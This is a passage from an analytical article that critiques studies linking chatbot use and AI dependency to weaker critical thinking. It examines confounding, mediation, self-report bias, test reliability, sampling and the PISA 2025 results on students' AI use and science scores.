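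In the matrix, education correlates at −0.34 with AI use and at 0.34 with critical thinking. The calculation subtracts the product of those two numbers from the original correlation, then rescales the result to allow for the variance removed:

(−0.49 − (−0.34 × 0.34)) ÷ √((1 − 0.34²) × (1 − 0.34²)) = −0.374 ÷ 0.884 ≈ −0.42

Holding education constant weakens the correlation from −0.49 to −0.42, and the shared variance falls from 24% to 18%. Education explains some of the relationship, but most of it remains.

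Age may be as much of a confounder, or more. Gerlich found that participants aged 17 to 25 used AI the most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores, while those over 45 used it the least and had the highest. The youngest participants had also had less time to finish a degree or learn at work which sources to trust.

Gerlich gives no correlations for age and didn't include it in the regression, so nobody can do the same calculation for age from the published figures. If age correlated at −0.5 with AI use and 0.5 with critical thinking, holding age constant would weaken the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to −0.32. For that relationship to vanish, the two age correlations would have to reach −0.7 and 0.7, which is unlikely. But age, education, occupation and attitudes to technology could together explain a large part of the relationship.

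### Why the mediation analysis can't show a decline

Gerlich argues that AI use leads people to offload more thinking, and that offloading weakens their critical thinking. The evidence is a *mediation analysis*, which splits the relationship between two measures into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't. The total relationship between AI use and critical thinking was a regression slope of −0.42, which matches the partial correlation above only by coincidence. Of this, −0.25 ran through offloading and −0.17 did not, so offloading appeared to account for about 60% of the relationship.

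The calculation assumes that AI use came first, then offloading, then weaker thinking. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for researchers, explains that the data have to support the assumed order. Gerlich asked all the questions at the same time, so the answers can't show which came first. The order could just as well be reversed, with people who dislike weighing evidence handing more tasks to their devices and so using more AI.

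The figures in the summary table fit both accounts about equally well. The standardised path from AI use through offloading to critical thinking is −0.39, and the reverse path is −0.36. Surveys that measure everything only once generally have this problem. In *The indirect association between psychological resilience and prosocial behavior through cognitive reappraisal*, a study of Chinese college students, the proposed path was 0.180 and the reverse path was 0.183. Comparing the models' fit doesn't help when there are only three measures, because both models reproduce the correlations exactly.

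The estimates may also be badly wrong even if the assumed order is right. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* notes that mediation analyses of one-time data can be highly biased, in a direction researchers can't determine, and that a single measurement makes it hard to claim that anything changed. Gerlich's survey compares people who use AI more with people who use it less, and their critical thinking could differ even if nobody's had declined.

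Gerlich also interviewed 50 participants, and some described a decline. One said the more they used AI, the less they felt the need to solve problems alone. Such reports are a good reason to investigate, but people may notice they are doing less of something and wrongly conclude they have become worse at it. Gerlich recommends following people over several years and running experiments that vary how much AI they use.

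### Confidence and checking at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT. Each described three specific tasks they had done with AI, which people can probably recall more accurately than their general habits. The researchers kept 936 of these examples.

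Participants said they had done some critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, which would, for example, lower a 60% chance to 43%. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with odds about 30% higher. People who were more confident that they could evaluate the AI's answers were also more likely to report thinking critically. General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for confidence on the particular task.

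The survey also asked whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took, from recalling facts to evaluating work. Respondents usually answered that they took less. The share of such answers was highest for comprehension, at 79%, and lowest for evaluation, at 55%.

These results can be read as a sign of a decline in thinking. Participants reported no critical thinking in four out of ten examples, and some of their reasons are worrying. Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 44 a lack of time, and 58 had trouble checking its answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. A salesperson with a daily quota said there wasn't much time to think about the results. Lee and colleagues argue that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may get too little practice to do it well.

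Berger (2025) went further in the *Fortune* article *AI might already be warping our brains*, whose headline presented "atrophied and unprepared" judgement as the new study's warning. The phrase comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The study did not measure anyone's skills, so it could not show whether any had atrophied.

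The other reading is that people shifted their thinking to different parts of the work. Lee and colleagues describe people moving effort from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. For example, 114 participants checked the AI's output against outside sources. One, a nurse, compared a ChatGPT leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with the hospital's own guidelines. Another participant found that adapting AI-generated code took more effort than writing it would have.

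On this reading, the examples without critical thinking may also be harmless. Microsoft Research later said the survey suggested that people may check less when they think little is at stake, and more thoroughly when more is. A summary of a routine meeting doesn't need the same scrutiny as a medical leaflet.

The survey can't show which reading is right, because it has no comparable tasks done without AI. People might have thought critically about 80% of these tasks on their own, or about 50%. "Less effort" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues note that it could mean doing the same thinking with help, handing the thinking to the AI, or thinking less. It could also mean that participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, and the researchers found that some had.

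The link with confidence could also have different explanations. Confidence in the AI may lead people to stop checking, but people who check may also find mistakes and lose confidence. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't establish causation. They also didn't measure how often the AI was wrong, so we can't tell whether people checked too little.

The self-confidence result is still relevant to dependency. If people need to be able to do a task themselves to check an AI's work on it, losing the skill would also make them worse at using the AI. The survey only weakly supports this, because people can be confident without being competent.

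### When one person supplies both answers

In both surveys, participants rated their own thinking as well as their use of AI or their confidence in it. This can create or inflate a correlation, because anything that affects how a person answers questions may affect both ratings. Psychologists call this problem *common method bias*.

People who like to see themselves as independent thinkers may overstate how often they question sources and understate how often they ask a chatbot for help. If this self-image correlates at 0.5 with people's ratings of their critical thinking and at −0.5 with their ratings of their AI use, and nothing else connects the two ratings, they will correlate at 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. People who have heard that AI weakens thinking may also give answers that fit that claim. In the survey of workers, someone who remembers pasting in an answer unchecked may justify it by rating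 the AI as highly capable.

Some biases work in the opposite direction. People who agree with almost any statement would report both more AI use and more critical thinking, which could hide a real negative relationship. So when both measures are self-reported, researchers can't assume that the true relationship is always weaker than the one they found.

A more recent survey has the same problem. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. In a single 7-to-10-minute questionnaire, students rated their thinking habits in coursework, their trust in generative AI and their routine use of it. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, students rated themselves 0.41 standard deviations lower on critical thinking and 0.66 lower on reflection (monitoring their own understanding).

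Self-image alone could produce a relationship of −0.41 only if it correlated at about 0.64 with both ratings, in opposite directions. A relationship of −0.66 would require correlations of about 0.81. Self-image is therefore unlikely to explain all of the result for reflection, though it could explain a good part of either result.

As a precaution, Choudhuri and colleagues asked about thinking habits before mentioning AI use, shuffled the questions within each block, and checked that students were paying attention. They also ran Harman's single-factor test, which checks whether one factor explains most of the variation in answers. The largest factor explained 26.6%, well below the usual threshold of 50%, so they concluded that common method bias was not a concern.

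That conclusion is too strong. The survey covered ten scales, so a bias that affected only the answers on AI use and reflection could distort the relationship between them without dominating the whole questionnaire. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, which used the same test, calls it "at best, a weak diagnostic" and adds that answers people give on the same occasion are the most exposed to this bias.

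Choudhuri and colleagues say they report associations rather than causation, but they suggest that students may be entering a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens their habits of thought and makes them rely on it more. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same students over time. They could also reduce the shared bias by replacing one of the two self-ratings with chat histories or a scored critical-thinking test.

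## Dependency scores compared with critical-thinking tests

A critical-thinking test with right and wrong answers removes one weakness of the 2025 surveys, because people can't raise their scores by thinking well of themselves. A large study could correlate scores on such a test with scores on a dependency questionnaire, but worse results among dependent people wouldn't reliably show that chatbots weaken thinking, nor would better results reliably show that they amplify it. This is partly because of what the tests measure and partly because of the limits of correlation.

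### What the tests ask

In the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, people read short passages and judge the statements that follow each one. Dziubanovska and Maslii, in *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, list its five parts: drawing inferences, recognising unstated assumptions, deduction, interpretation and evaluating arguments. The score is the number of correct answers.

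The California Critical Thinking Skills Test is also multiple-choice. It is based on a definition of critical thinking that the philosopher Peter Facione and a panel of experts drew up in 1990. It gives a total score and separate scores for skills such as analysis, inference and evaluation.

The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment describes everyday situations and has people respond to each one twice. They first write their own answer, which a marker scores against a guide, and then choose from a list of answers. The written half is meant to identify people who can spot the flaw in an argument when it appears in a list but don't think of it by themselves.

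The Cognitive Reflection Test is much shorter. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, and the score is the number of questions a person gets right.

In the table, the first three questions are invented in the style of each test, and the last is a real one.

| Test | Sample question | Answer that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser | "The library should open on Sundays so that students have somewhere quiet to work." Does the speaker assume that some students lack a quiet place on Sundays? | Yes |
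| California | Everyone who passed the course handed in a project. Amina handed in a project. Did she pass? | Impossible to tell |
| Halpern | A newspaper reports that children who take music lessons get better marks, and urges all parents to pay for lessons. What else would you want to know? | Whether families who pay for lessons differ in other ways, such as income |
| Cognitive Reflection | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? | 5 cents |

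In one question on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) gave 376 American adults a newer version of the test with four questions. When asked how many sheep a farmer had left if he had 15 and all but 8 died, 84% correctly answered 8. Only 35% correctly answered that there is no dirt in a hole three feet deep, wide and long.

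The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. It doesn't require them to weigh evidence or assess an argument, so it covers much less of critical thinking than the other three tests.

### Skill and the willingness to use it

All four tests mainly measure skill. They prompt people to look for a flaw or a hidden assumption, and most people who take a test make an effort. In ordinary life, nobody prompts them. *Associations between generative AI usage orientations and critical thinking disposition* points out that someone can have reasoning skills without choosing to use them consistently. Psychologists call the willingness to use them a *disposition*. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, describe a theory that divides this disposition into an inclination to question things, a sense of when questioning is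 needed, and the ability to do it. A student who is good at finding flaws in arguments may still hand in a chatbot's essay unread because they are tired or don't care about the course.

Disposition matters because dependency includes becoming less willing to do a task alone. Someone who relies on a chatbot could gradually stop using a skill while their test score stayed the same. But researchers nearly always measure disposition by asking people to rate statements such as "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements," so the score is again based on people's opinions of their own thinking.

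Lau and colleagues' results suggest that people's opinion of their own critical thinking can be a poor guide to their skill. They wrote a questionnaire about how critically people think when they use AI. Scores on it correlated at 0.70 with a general questionnaire on critical-thinking disposition, but explained only about 1% of the variance in Cognitive Reflection Test scores. People who rated themselves as more critical got slightly fewer of the test's questions right, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

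Lau and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They blame the reflection test, saying that scores on it depend on general intelligence, numeracy and having seen the questions before. Familiarity is a real problem, as they cite studies in which 40% to 50% or more of online and student participants had already seen questions from the test. Numeracy is a less convincing explanation, because this version includes questions that need little arithmetic, such as one about how many sheep survived. Flaws in the test also don't show that the self-ratings are accurate.

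### What the studies found

Few studies have paired a dependency questionnaire with a scored test. The closest match to the proposal is the Indonesian study *Pengaruh Ketergantungan AI Generatif terhadap Kemampuan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa* ("Effect of Generative AI Dependence ..."). In the 2025/2026 academic year, 362 students filled in Goh's 11-item Generative AI Dependency Scale and took a 16-question test based on Facione's theory. Students with higher dependency scores did worse on the test, after adjustment for gender, age and how often they used AI.

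The relationship between dependency and test scores was weak. The four factors in the statistical model together explained 5.3% of the variance in scores, so dependency alone explained at most that much and probably less. If dependency explained all 5.3%, its correlation with scores would be about −0.23, and a student one standard deviation above average in dependency would be expected to score at about the 41st percentile instead of the 50th. Dependency must have added at least about one percentage point to the variance explained, because a smaller effect would not have been statistically significant in a sample of this size.

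Adjusting for frequency of use also makes the result harder to interpret. If using chatbots weakens thinking, holding the amount of use constant removes part of the effect the study was meant to detect. The adjusted analysis compares students who use AI equally often but feel differently about it.

The students also did everything online, so they could have opened a chatbot during the test. If the more dependent students did, their scores would be too high and the true relationship would be stronger than the published one. Participants can use AI even with an interviewer present. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bari, Islam and colleagues, 2026), interviewers asked each participant seven short reasoning questions, and 20 of the 22 reported answering them without AI.

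Bari and colleagues found a correlation of −0.36 between the number of correct answers and agreement with "AI has reduced my patience to struggle with problems". This is only one survey statement, and several others could have produced a headline number. With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −0.68 to +0.07. The study is a useful pilot for a larger one, but it provides almost no evidence about how strong the relationship is, or even whether there is one.

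While validating the dependency scale, Goh found that higher scores correlated with lower task performance and lower critical thinking. But the thesis's summary doesn't include the size of the correlations or how Goh measured the two outcomes, so this finding can't count as evidence from a scored test.

A much larger study relied on students' ratings of their own thinking instead of a critical-thinking test. In *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*, Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026) surveyed 722 students at a medical college in Tamil Nadu and concluded that greater dependence goes with "diminished critical thinking". The students rated themselves on 20 statements about their habits of thought, for a total between 20 and 100. Among the 695 who used generative AI, this total correlated at −0.25 with Goh's dependency scale. After adjustment for age, gender, year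 of study and whether they came from a town or a village, a student with the highest possible dependency score would be expected to rate themselves only about 6 points lower than one with the lowest.

The subscales provide some evidence that circular items did not produce the study's result. If they had, Goh's subscale on negative consequences should have had the strongest link with critical thinking, but it had the weakest, at −0.16. The subscale on withdrawal, about feeling irritable or frustrated without AI, had the strongest, at −0.27.

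Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, found a stronger link (−0.38) between dependence and critical thinking. They asked about the two on separate occasions, so a passing mood should not have affected both sets of answers, but a student's lasting self-image would still affect both. They note that they measured disposition to think critically, not performance on a reasoning test, and that their measure of clinical reasoning doesn't show how accurately students diagnose patients.

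Other surveys found different results. Putra and Astuti gave 408 Indonesian students a different dependency scale and a critical-thinking questionnaire, and found a strong positive relationship. *Does AI Dependency Hinder or Enhance Critical Thinking?* found no direct relationship among 112 students, while *The Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence Use and Critical Thinking Among University Students* (2026) found a correlation of −0.19 among 143. The last two results are compatible, because a sample of 112 is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of −0.19 from zero. The strong positive result is harder to reconcile with the rest. It may partly reflect a tendency among some students to agree with any statement, a problem that a test with right and wrong answers would avoid.

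Lau and colleagues gave the same 376 adults both Goh's dependency scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their paper relates each measure only to the new questionnaire, but they already have the data to test directly how the two are related.

### How noisy measures shrink a correlation

The true relationship might be stronger than the weak results suggest, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. Someone may misread a question, guess well, or fill in a questionnaire on a bad day. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that doesn't come from random error. The correlation a study can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

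Suppose the true correlation between dependency and critical thinking is −0.30. The dependency questionnaire has a reliability of 0.84, like the instrumental part of the LLM-D12, and the thinking test is a short one with a reliability of 0.60:

−0.30 × √(0.84 × 0.60) = −0.30 × 0.71 ≈ −0.21

When the correlation weakens from −0.30 to −0.21, the shared variance falls by half, from 9% to about 4.5%. Researchers then need about 170 participants instead of about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Doubling the test's length with questions of the same quality would help by raising its reliability from 0.60 to 0.75.

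Researchers can use the reliabilities of two measures to estimate what their correlation would have been without random error. Siva and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.84, which would turn their correlation of −0.25 into about −0.28, so random error isn't hiding a strong relationship in that study. But the correction also scales up any shared bias from students rating themselves on both measures.

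Sometimes a test is so noisy that a strong correlation should arouse suspicion. Dziubanovska and Maslii gave 210 economics students in Ukraine an adapted Watson-Glaser test with a maximum of 26 points and asked about their AI habits. They did not score dependency, but test scores correlated at 0.59 with how often students said they checked AI answers against other sources. That is much stronger than the relationships with scored tests in the Indonesian study and in Bari and colleagues' study, and it would be good evidence that careful users are better thinkers if the test were less noisy.

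The critical-thinking scores are weak evidence because luck could explain most of the differences between students. Students averaged 15.9 out of 26, or 61%. If every student had the same 61% chance on each one-point question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.48, and the actual figure was 2.47. Luck produces less spread when some questions are much harder than others, so the test may still have picked up some real differences, but not many.

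The correlations between the test's five parts and its total score also suggest low reliability. They averaged 0.48, when five completely unrelated parts that vary equally would each correlate with their total at about 0.45. That implies a reliability of roughly 0.15, so even a perfect measure of a habit that matched true ability exactly would be expected to correlate with the scores at only about 0.39.

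Another result in the same paper also fits badly with the 0.59 correlation. Dziubanovska and Maslii used a model to try to identify high scorers from three answers about AI habits, including the one about checking. Given one high scorer and one other student, the model would rank the high scorer first 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If checking correlated with the score at 0.59, the answer about checking should be enough on its own to reach about 80%.

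### Samples of students and samples of users

The correlation also depends on who takes part. Most of these studies recruited university students, who are more alike than adults in general. Nearly all of them use chatbots, and all have passed entrance exams. When people differ less on either measure, the correlation between the two tends to be weaker. If dependency and test scores correlate at −0.30 among all adults, and students' dependency scores are only 60% as spread out, the correlation among students would be about −0.19. The same measurement error as before would reduce it to about −0.13 or weaker.

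The Indian medical students, for example, had a median dependency score of 2.1 out of 5, and half of them scored between 1.6 and 2.7. Few reported strong dependence, so the study provides little evidence about people who are strongly dependent. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of students in North America, median self-rated critical thinking fell steadily from the quarter who used AI least to the quarter who used it most. A survey of the top quarter alone would have missed most of that decline.

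Selection can also create a correlation where there was none. For example, a university might have 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of strong or weak reasoning and heavy or light chatbot use, so that reasoning and chatbot use are unrelated. Suppose it admits all the strong reasoners, plus the weak reasoners who used a chatbot heavily to polish their applications. Among the 300 students admitted, every light user is a strong reasoner, but only half of the heavy users are. The admissions process alone has produced a correlation of −0.5 between chatbot use and reasoning.

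Surveys restricted to AI users have a related problem, because they leave out people who never saw a need for a chatbot and people who tried one, decided it was making them lazy, and stopped. Siva and colleagues excluded only 27 students this way, too few to matter much. Lau and colleagues' two surveys may show a larger effect. In the survey open to any adult, dependency did not correlate with how critically people said they think when using AI (−0.01). In the second survey, of 290 people, which excluded anyone who never used AI, the correlation was +0.19. Excluding non-users could explain the difference, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

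### What each result would leave open

Suppose a study avoids all these problems by using a long test, supervised conditions and a broad sample, and finds a correlation of −0.30 between dependency and critical-thinking scores. The people with high dependency scores may have become worse at critical thinking because they left it to a chatbot, or they may have turned to a chatbot because they were already worse at it.

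Researchers have paid less attention to the second possibility. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, notes that most work treats critical thinking as a consequence of dependence on AI, and proposes treating it as a predictor instead. Zuin and Donadel did the same with 383 Italian students, 332 of whom had used generative AI in the previous three months. They assumed that a critical disposition comes first and affects how often students use AI output without changing it. They concluded that critical thinking acts as a "protective filter", though its strength can vary with how worn out students are by making decisions.

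Zuin and Donadel's one-time survey can't show which came first either, but their account is as plausible as the usual one, and both predict a negative correlation. Both could be true. Weak reasoners might lean on chatbots, get less practice as a result, and fall further behind.

A third explanation is confounding, where another factor affects both dependency and critical-thinking scores. A student who struggles with the language of instruction may use a chatbot to get through the reading, and may also do badly on a test made up of dense paragraphs. Lack of time or sleep could also do both. In the Indian medical college, final-year students had the highest dependency scores and the lowest self-rated critical thinking, while first-year students had the reverse. The relationship between dependency and critical thinking was −0.25 before adjustment for year, age, gender and residence, and −0.13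 after. The two figures come from different statistical methods and aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that these characteristics account for a good part of the link.

A correlation of zero would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose strong reasoners take up chatbots more eagerly than others. In September, the future heavy users average 66 marks on a thinking test and everyone else averages 60. Over the year, heavy use lowers the first group's average by 6 marks. In June both groups average 60, the correlation is zero, and a researcher who tests people only then sees no sign of harm. A positive correlation wouldn't prove that AI had helped either, since the heavy users might have started further ahead.

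Even if a correlation of zero did mean that chatbots had no effect on unaided thinking, it would show at most that they are neutral tools. Evidence of amplification would require people to perform better with AI than without it, and this design tests them only without it. People who scored 60 unaided might score 90 with a chatbot, or 55, and the correlation would be the same.

### Judging AI answers

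Supporters of the amplifier view might object that traditional tests miss skills people gain from using chatbots. Someone who works with a chatbot may be getting better at catching its mistakes and worse at syllogisms, and a traditional test would measure only the loss. Lau and colleagues make a version of this argument. Standard tests give people an argument and its evidence to examine, whereas a chatbot's answer may be fluent and wrong, and the user can't inspect how the system arrived at it. The user has to decide whether to trust the answer, which often requires checking other sources.

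Lau and colleagues tried to measure this with their critical thinking in AI use scale. They started with 90 statements and cut them to 13 over several rounds of studies. Five are about checking AI content and its sources, four about trying to understand how AI produces its answers, and four about AI's wider effects, such as what it does to the environment and who it helps or hurts. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. The total is the average of the three parts, so the statements about wider effects make up a third of it. Thinking about those effects is worthwhile, but someone could do it often and still believe a false answer.

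The scale also relies on self-report, so Lau and colleagues checked it against a task with right answers. They showed 191 adults 12 statements, half of them false, in a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some statements came with a link to a page that had the relevant facts. Others had a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page, or no link. People marked each statement correct, incorrect or unsure. Their accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on the scale. The scale explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25.

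Most of the advantage came from statements without a useful link, where each extra point on the scale was associated with about 10 percentage points more correct answers. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. That may be right, but "unsure" always counted as wrong, so someone who guessed every time would get about half the statements right, while someone who always answered "unsure" would get none. High scorers may just have been more willing to commit to an answer, or have known more facts to begin with. The scale also explained only 2% of the variance in how much checking people reported, which suggests that checking wasn't the whole reason for their accuracy.

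A writing task in the same study shows how much more predictive a scale can look when people rate themselves. Participants spent five minutes writing about the effects of AI and rated the depth of their own writing. GPT-4o also scored its depth, and its scores agreed well with those from a second model, Claude Opus 4.1. The scale explained 9% of the variance in participants' self-ratings but only 3% in GPT-4o's scores.

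The scale is therefore a weak substitute for a scored task. Its near-zero and slightly positive correlations with dependency show only that dependent users don't describe themselves as careless, not that they are good at judging AI answers. All 13 statements are worded so that agreement raises the score, so a habit of agreeing could account for some of the +0.19 correlation.

The fact-checking task is more useful. Half of its statements were false, whereas users of a good chatbot have to find a few errors among many correct answers, so fewer false statements would make it more realistic. It can't replace an unaided test, but a study that gave people both could show whether heavy users had lost one skill while gaining the other. The 191 participants who did the fact-checking didn't fill in a dependency questionnaire, so their results can't show whether dependent users are better or worse at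 it.

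## PISA 2025 and other comparisons of chatbot use with academic results

School tests offer much larger samples than the studies of critical thinking, and students don't mark themselves. The largest is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. The results, published in September 2026, are the first since chatbots became common.

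Students take the PISA test at school under supervision, so their scores measure unaided performance. Schleicher (2026) notes in *PISA 2025*, a commentary on the results, that students don't revise for the test and that it doesn't affect their grades. They therefore have little reason to cheat but also little reason to try hard, and they reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

### What the OECD asked about AI

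The OECD asked students how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT for four kinds of schoolwork. Students could answer never or almost never, about once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, or every day or almost every day. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* gives the average share of students in OECD countries who used them at least once or twice a week.

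| Purpose | At least once or twice a week |
|---|---|
| To help me learn | 45.5% |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31.2% |
| Summarising a text they had to read | 29.7% |
| Drafting texts for writing assignments | 28.8% |

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, the results chapter on AI, reports that only about one student in five used chatbots almost daily, while 14% never or almost never used them for any of the four purposes. *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, puts the latter share at almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam.

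These questions measure reliance, not dependency, because they don't cover what students can or will do without a chatbot. "To help me learn" is also vague. One student might mean having a chatbot explain photosynthesis and then quiz them on it, and another might mean getting the answers to a worksheet.

### The 28-point gap

Students who didn't use AI for three tasks (research, summarising and drafting) scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a difference the OECD treats as roughly a year of schooling. The gap is larger between the least and most frequent users. The Star reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts averaged 509 points, while those who did so almost every day averaged 481. This 28-point difference is adjusted for social background.

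The gap is equivalent to nearly a year and a half of schooling, but it is small compared with how much 15-year-olds differ from each other. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that one standard deviation was about 100 points, or five "years". A gap of 28 points is therefore about 0.28 standard deviations, which would put the average daily drafter at roughly the 39th percentile of students who never draft with AI. If equal numbers of students had given each of the five answers, and scores had fallen steadily from 509 to 481, the correlation between drafting with AI and science scores would be only about −0.10, meaning the two would share 1% of their variance. Social background accounts for about 12% of the variance in science scores within countries, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary*, and the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students averages 85 points.

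Adjusting for social background probably made the link between daily AI use and poor results look stronger, although it usually weakens such links between technology and results. The OECD found that students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, and frequent users from better-off ones. Since better-off students generally score higher, their background should have hidden some of the gap. Daily users also reported more curiosity, which normally goes with higher science scores. So these two obvious confounders can't easily explain why daily users did worse, which makes the result more worrying.

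Careless answering could explain part of this pattern. Some students rush through a questionnaire and tick the last box in every row. They would appear to be very curious and to use AI every day, and if they also rushed through the science questions, they would score low. Researchers could check this by excluding students who gave the same answer to every question.

The adjustment also accounted only for social background. Students who spent many hours a day at school on games and social media did much worse in science than those who spent up to an hour. If the same students use chatbots every day, some of the gap may come from their other screen use.

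### Who counts as a non-user

The 28-point gap is between students who use AI for drafting and students who don't, though The Star's headline presents it as a gap between students who use AI and students who don't. A student who asks a chatbot for explanations every evening but writes their own essays counts as a non-user in this comparison.

Many students who don't use AI to draft texts probably use it for other schoolwork. In Scotland, 62% of pupils never or almost never used AI to draft texts, but only 32% never or almost never used it for any schoolwork. The other 30%, nearly half of the non-drafters, used it for something else. The comparison between drafters and non-drafters therefore reflects how students use AI as much as whether they use it. It is consistent with the view that asking for an explanation and asking for a finished text have different effects.

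The gap also varies widely between countries. Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, reports that students who regularly used AI to draft assignments scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand. In Thailand and Macao, however, those who did so weekly or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates. It seems more likely that different kinds of students use AI this way in each country than that the same habit damages learning in New Zealand and improves it in Thailand. Where good internet connections and paid accounts are scarce, for instance, regular users may mostly be students with other advantages, while elsewhere they may more often be students who find writing hard. But lessons and homework also differ between countries, so the effects of AI may differ too.

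Comparing countries doesn't help much. Countries where students used AI more tended to have lower average science scores. The two measures shared 16% of their variance, a correlation of −0.4. That is much stronger than the correlation of roughly −0.10 for individual students, partly because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Among high-scoring countries, students in Singapore and Korea use AI a lot for schoolwork, while students in Japan and Estonia use it less. The OECD suggests that lower-performing school systems may have adopted AI faster to catch up, in which case low scores would be the cause of AI use, not the result.

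### Weekly users and critical users

Some results look better for chatbots. Among students who used AI "to help me learn", weekly users scored about the same as non-users after adjustment for social background. Those who used it almost every day, or twice a month or less, scored lower. For research and summarising, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than both daily users and those who used it once or twice a year, but no better than non-users. Moderate users had a smaller advantage for drafting.

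The Star reports that weekly users who wanted help with learning outscored everyone else, including non-users. The OECD makes the safer claim that these users and non-users perform similarly once social background is taken into account. Both could be accurate if the weekly users' lead was very small, or if it came from their better-off families and disappeared after adjustment.

Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, suggests a "Goldilocks effect", in which moderate AI use is best. That may be right, but weekly users also generally reported the most motivation to learn for its own sake. Someone who uses a chatbot once or twice a week may be an organised student who turns to it when stuck and would have done well anyway.

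Students who asked a chatbot to summarise a text twice a year scored lower in science than those who never did, and lower than those who did it every week. Such rare use can't plausibly have lowered their scores noticeably, so most of the difference must come from who these students are or how they answer questionnaires. If these factors can produce a gap between students who never use AI and students who hardly ever use it, they could also account for much of the gap between non-users and daily users.

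Another encouraging figure, reported by The Star, is that daily users whose lessons regularly required them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher than other daily users. The figure is based on what teachers set, so it doesn't show that these students were more critical when they used AI on their own. About six in ten students said they had been given such a task, and better-off students were more likely to say so. Among all students, the OECD found no link on average between these tasks and science scores after accounting for the social background of students and schools. At least part of the 13 points may therefore reflect the schools these students attend. Tasks on judging online information in general were linked to higher scores after the same adjustment, so teaching students to check sources may still be worthwhile.

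### What a curve does to a correlation

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. If scores rise as chatbot use goes from low to moderate and then fall by the same amount as use becomes heavy, the rise and fall cancel out and the correlation is zero, however steep the curve.

PISA's pattern for "to help me learn" is more awkward than a single hump, because non-users score well too. The numbers below are invented, but have roughly that shape:

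| How often students use AI to help them learn | Average score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Never or almost never | 500 |
| Once or twice a year | 485 |
| Once or twice a month | 490 |
| Once or twice a week | 500 |
| Every day or almost every day | 485 |

Daily users score 15 points below weekly users, but the correlation between use and scores is −0.02, with equal numbers of students in each row and a standard deviation of 100 points. Reporting only the correlation would make AI use look unrelated to results.

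The correlation also changes with the sample. It is about +0.06 among students who use AI between once a year and twice a week, and about −0.07 among weekly and daily users. Two teams could survey different parts of the same school system and correctly calculate correlations with opposite signs. These correlations are tiny because the invented gaps are small, but a steeper curve could hide larger effects in the same way.

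This matters for studies that correlate dependency scores with academic results, because they usually report one number for the whole sample. Adding the square of the use score to the statistical model, a common remedy, would miss part of the pattern in the table, because it lets the line bend only once and the pattern bends more than once. It is simpler and safer to report the average result at each level of use, as the OECD did, and to keep people who never use AI separate from those who seldom do.

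### Harm, or weaker students seeking help

The curve doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the differences in scores. PISA tests each student once, so its results don't show how well daily users did in science before they had a chatbot. Schleicher acknowledges that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI, and the OECD says that its findings do not necessarily imply a negative effect.

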